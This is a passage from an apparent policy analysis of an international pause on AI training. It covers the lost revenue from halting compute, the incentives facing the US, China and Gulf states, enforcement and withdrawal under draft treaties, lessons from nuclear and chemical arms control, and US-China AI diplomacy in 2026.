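15,700 MW / 100 MW × $200 million ≈ $31 billion a month.

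This figure is an upper bound for the listed sites, because many of their chips are older and earn less, and most sites run below full capacity. The list covers about 46 percent of the world's AI compute, so stopping all AI compute worldwide could cost up to $68 billion a month. Owners would save very little by switching the chips off, since they have already paid for them and electricity costs less than 3 percent of revenue.

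A pause that stopped only training would cost less than a full stop. If half the compute goes to training and research, as at OpenAI in 2025, the loss at the listed sites would be at most $16 billion a month. If the share is 10 to 40 percent, as older estimates for all AI work suggest, the loss would be $3 billion to $13 billion. Owners could recover part of that by using the idle chips for inference. However, MIRI's plan would switch off any chips inspectors could not verify, so in the first months it could cost nearly as much as a full stop.

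Revenue understates the loss to users, who often value a service at more than they pay for it, and omits the loss to investors, who are counting on better models. Companies and governments will spend almost $1 trillion on data centers in 2026, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues. That is more per month than even the $68 billion, and much of it would make no sense if developers could not train larger models. For Taiwan and South Korea, cancelled chip orders would probably be the main cost of joining.

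The loss of $31 billion a month is about $377 billion a year, or 1.1 percent of American GDP. Counting only lost revenue, a one-year stop would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of a disaster as costly as a year of American output by more than 1.1 percentage points. Many people who fear superintelligence think the danger is far greater than that. But a leader who expects a rival to cheat, or thinks a pause would only postpone the disaster, would expect a much smaller benefit.

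### What each government would give up

The United States would give up a lead, and China would have to accept that American companies kept about seven times as much compute for the uses the agreement still allowed. AI Frontiers argues that both countries face the same main dangers, and that China would therefore have a strong incentive to agree if the United States slowed down at home and offered mutual inspections. This is plausible if China's leaders fear the technology more than they fear American power. Otherwise, a country six months behind could use the American slowdown to catch up, and would have a reason to prolong the negotiations.

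US chip policy also makes an American offer harder for China to trust. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), the Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips on November 16, 2026, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. The change covered chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. Asia Times reported that Chinese state media and commentators say Washington sought AI talks because it fears China is pulling ahead. Anyone in Beijing who believes this would see an American proposal to pause as a reason to continue developing AI.

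Executives linked to Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX have urged a slowdown, while the heads of Nvidia and Meta want to press ahead, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026). Nvidia would have a lot to lose because a limit on training would give its customers less reason to buy new chips.

Host states that have put public money into data centers have more at stake than their small share of compute suggests. The first gigawatt of Stargate UAE could earn up to $2 billion a month, so a complete stop would cost up to $24 billion a year on a $30 billion cluster. American companies would own most of the chips and bear much of that loss. The UAE would lose its income from the site and a central part of its economic strategy. Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, which backs Humain, could lose its investment before most of the planned sites had earned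 anything.

A pause on training alone would be much easier for both countries to accept, because public plans for the Gulf mostly describe inference, which could continue under inspection. Scher and colleagues suggest offering reluctant states security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, with sanctions if that fails. A guaranteed share of the world's permitted inference might persuade the UAE without much sacrifice by anyone else. Governments will probably become harder to persuade with time, because joining in 2027 would mostly mean giving up plans, but by 2030 it may mean giving up a working industry.

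### What would follow a violation

MIRI's draft treaty has the most detailed procedure for handling alleged violations. A government accused of breaking the treaty must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If the Executive Council finds a violation, it can impose more monitoring, require the government to give up AI hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend protective actions as severe as military strikes.

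Either the United States or China could block a finding against itself, just as it could block an inspection. The draft partly avoids this problem by letting any party with credible evidence act first and having the Council review the action afterward. In a dispute between the two, each would therefore have much the same means of pressure as without a treaty, but better information about what the other was doing.

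Refusing to sell new chips takes years to work and is having less effect on China. Nvidia's H200 is the most advanced chip that Chinese companies may buy with a license, but US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that they were ordering few while China built up its own supply. Chinese commentators broadly agree, according to Asia Times, that further restrictions would only speed up that work. Controls on memory and chipmaking machines are a stronger threat, because Huawei still cannot get enough memory.

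Sanctions have a mixed record. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear program in 2015 in return for relief from most UN sanctions. North Korea continued its program despite the sanctions that the Security Council imposed after its 2006 nuclear test. The United States and China are permanent members of the Security Council and could veto any sanctions against themselves.

Scher and colleagues cite the Stuxnet computer attack on Iran's centrifuges, the 1998 bombing of Iraq and the 2025 air strikes on Iranian nuclear sites as examples of sabotage and force. Neither Iraq nor Iran had nuclear weapons. Attacks on data centers could stop a country like the UAE from breaking a pause, but an American attack on a Chinese data center could start a nuclear war. The 2025 strikes did not settle the dispute with Iran, and the United States and Israel went to war with it again eight months later.

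Koopmanschap and Barten do not say what should trigger a response, how governments would settle disputes or what penalty would deter cheating. A good detection system would do little to deter a government that expected no serious response. Koopmanschap and Barten also assume that each country enforces the rules at home, and do not say how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement.

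A country could also leave openly. The United States withdrew from the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in 2019 after 32 years, citing Russian violations, although the treaty had no end date. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires 90 days' notice of withdrawal, and the Outer Space Treaty requires a year. Scher and colleagues found no ready precedent for their rule that a departing country must give up its large clusters. Under that rule, if the United States left, it would have to give up most of the world's AI chips just when it had decided it needed them. Hardly any president would do that, and no other country could force the United States to comply.

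Scher and colleagues list ways to make leaving an agreement harder. The United States and China could install switches that let each side permanently disable the other's clusters. Chips could need regular approval from several countries to keep working, or governments could put important sites in third countries that would seize them if a party left. Such measures would work only if governments put them in place before anyone wanted to leave. China could also use its switches against American data centers in a crisis unrelated to AI.

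### Nuclear and chemical arms control as a guide

People who think a pause is enforceable often compare it with arms control. The comparison works fairly well for inspecting private companies, less well for equipment with civilian uses, and badly for speed.

Inspections under other treaties suggest that private ownership of AI compute would not be a serious obstacle to inspecting it. International inspectors visit privately owned chemical plants under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Under the INF Treaty, Soviet inspectors monitored a missile plant in Utah owned by the company Hercules. By June 2025, 144 states had accepted visits by nuclear inspectors looking for undeclared material, according to Scher and colleagues.

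Most nuclear inspections, however, take place in countries without nuclear weapons. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty does not require the United States or China to open all their nuclear sites, whereas a pause on AI would have to start with those two countries. MIRI's rules for inspecting suspected hidden sites at short notice follow the Chemical Weapons Convention, but no government requested such an inspection in the convention's first 25 years. AI inspectors would also see more valuable secrets, because anyone who copies a company's code and weights can use them, whereas counting warheads does not reveal how to build one.

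Civilian use is a problem for nuclear inspectors too, because the same centrifuges can make fuel for power plants or material for bombs. But bomb material is much more highly enriched than ordinary fuel, and inspectors can measure the difference in a sample. A chip holds no similar physical evidence that it was used in a banned training run. The civilian AI industry is also much larger than the uranium enrichment industry, so its customers would press governments harder to loosen the rules.

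The largest difference is how fast a country could break out. Negotiators of the 2015 nuclear deal wanted to keep Iran about a year away from having enough enriched uranium for one bomb. At 40 percent of its theoretical speed, Colossus 2 could perform 10²⁷ FLOP in ten days. MIRI's draft allows five days for an explanation and one more for admitting inspectors. In those six days, the site could perform more computation than it took to train Grok 4.

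In practice, other countries would have more time than that. Developers usually need months to prepare a large run, fix its failures and complete post-training, and inspectors at a declared site would notice the change early. Scher and colleagues considered having governments dismantle the chips and the factories that make them, after which a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. They rejected this option because it would also end the safe use of existing models. Keeping the chips makes a pause cheaper and easier to accept, but it lets a country break out much faster.

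### Where diplomacy stands

No government has agreed to a compute limit, although the United States and China discussed AI repeatedly in 2026. According to *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* (Chen, 2026), the two countries planned talks for mid-September, the first official ones of Trump's second term to cover only AI. Shortly before those talks, the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) reported that AI was at the top of the agenda for the two leaders' next meeting because of fears of catastrophe.

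At that meeting, in Washington in late September, the governments set up a regular dialogue on AI "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and agreed to create a channel for AI incidents, according to official texts quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, as ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported. An incident channel would be useful in an emergency shutdown, when Washington might have to ask Beijing to switch off a site, but it does not oblige Beijing to comply.

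The dialogue's progress depends partly on who takes part. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* describes a mismatch at a 2024 US-China meeting on AI in Geneva, where the Americans sent technical experts while the Chinese delegation included political and foreign policy officials. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that without agencies that can evaluate models and define thresholds, the leaders' support produces "a channel rather than a process". A compute limit would need such agencies from the start.

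In Shenzhen on November 19, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Bessent said afterward that the two had agreed no major military operation should begin without human involvement. Neither government has explained how this would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). The agreement would not restrict training in any case. At home, Trump has favored voluntary measures, and in September technology executives signed an agreement with him that relies mainly on self-regulation.

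In 2026, 135 leaders raised concerns about AI at the UN's high-level week, up from three in 2017, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). At a summit in Barbados on November 23, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a framework within a year for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The next day, he asked the Security Council for common baselines for frontier systems and common methods of verifying risks, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). The baselines could one day include a compute threshold, but Guterres did not propose one. He leaves office at the end of December, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global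 Ai Safety Framework* (2026), so a successor will have to pursue his proposals.

Many poorer countries want more compute. Participants in Barbados proposed shared regional pools of AI chips, and in July China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the Global South. A pause could allow such pools if they were declared and inspected, and access to them might give poorer countries a reason to join.

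France, Canada and four other countries signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on November 9, together with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but set no common risk limits, according to The Next Web. The United States and China, which host most of the world's AI chips, did not sign. Neither did Google, which owns about a quarter of those chips, or Meta.

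Scher and colleagues outline stages by which governments might build up to a treaty. The Shenzhen understanding resembles part of the first stage, in which the United States and China jointly rule out certain uses of AI. The incident channel resembles part of the second, in which the two countries would also confidentially share the locations and computing capacity of their data centers and give notice of large training runs. They would negotiate a ban on large runs only in the third stage. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where agreeing to exchange lists of sites would be a modest next step. The United States would reveal relatively little in such an exchange, since anyone can already look up nearly half of the world's AI compute on Epoch AI's list. China would reveal more because its sites are much harder to find.
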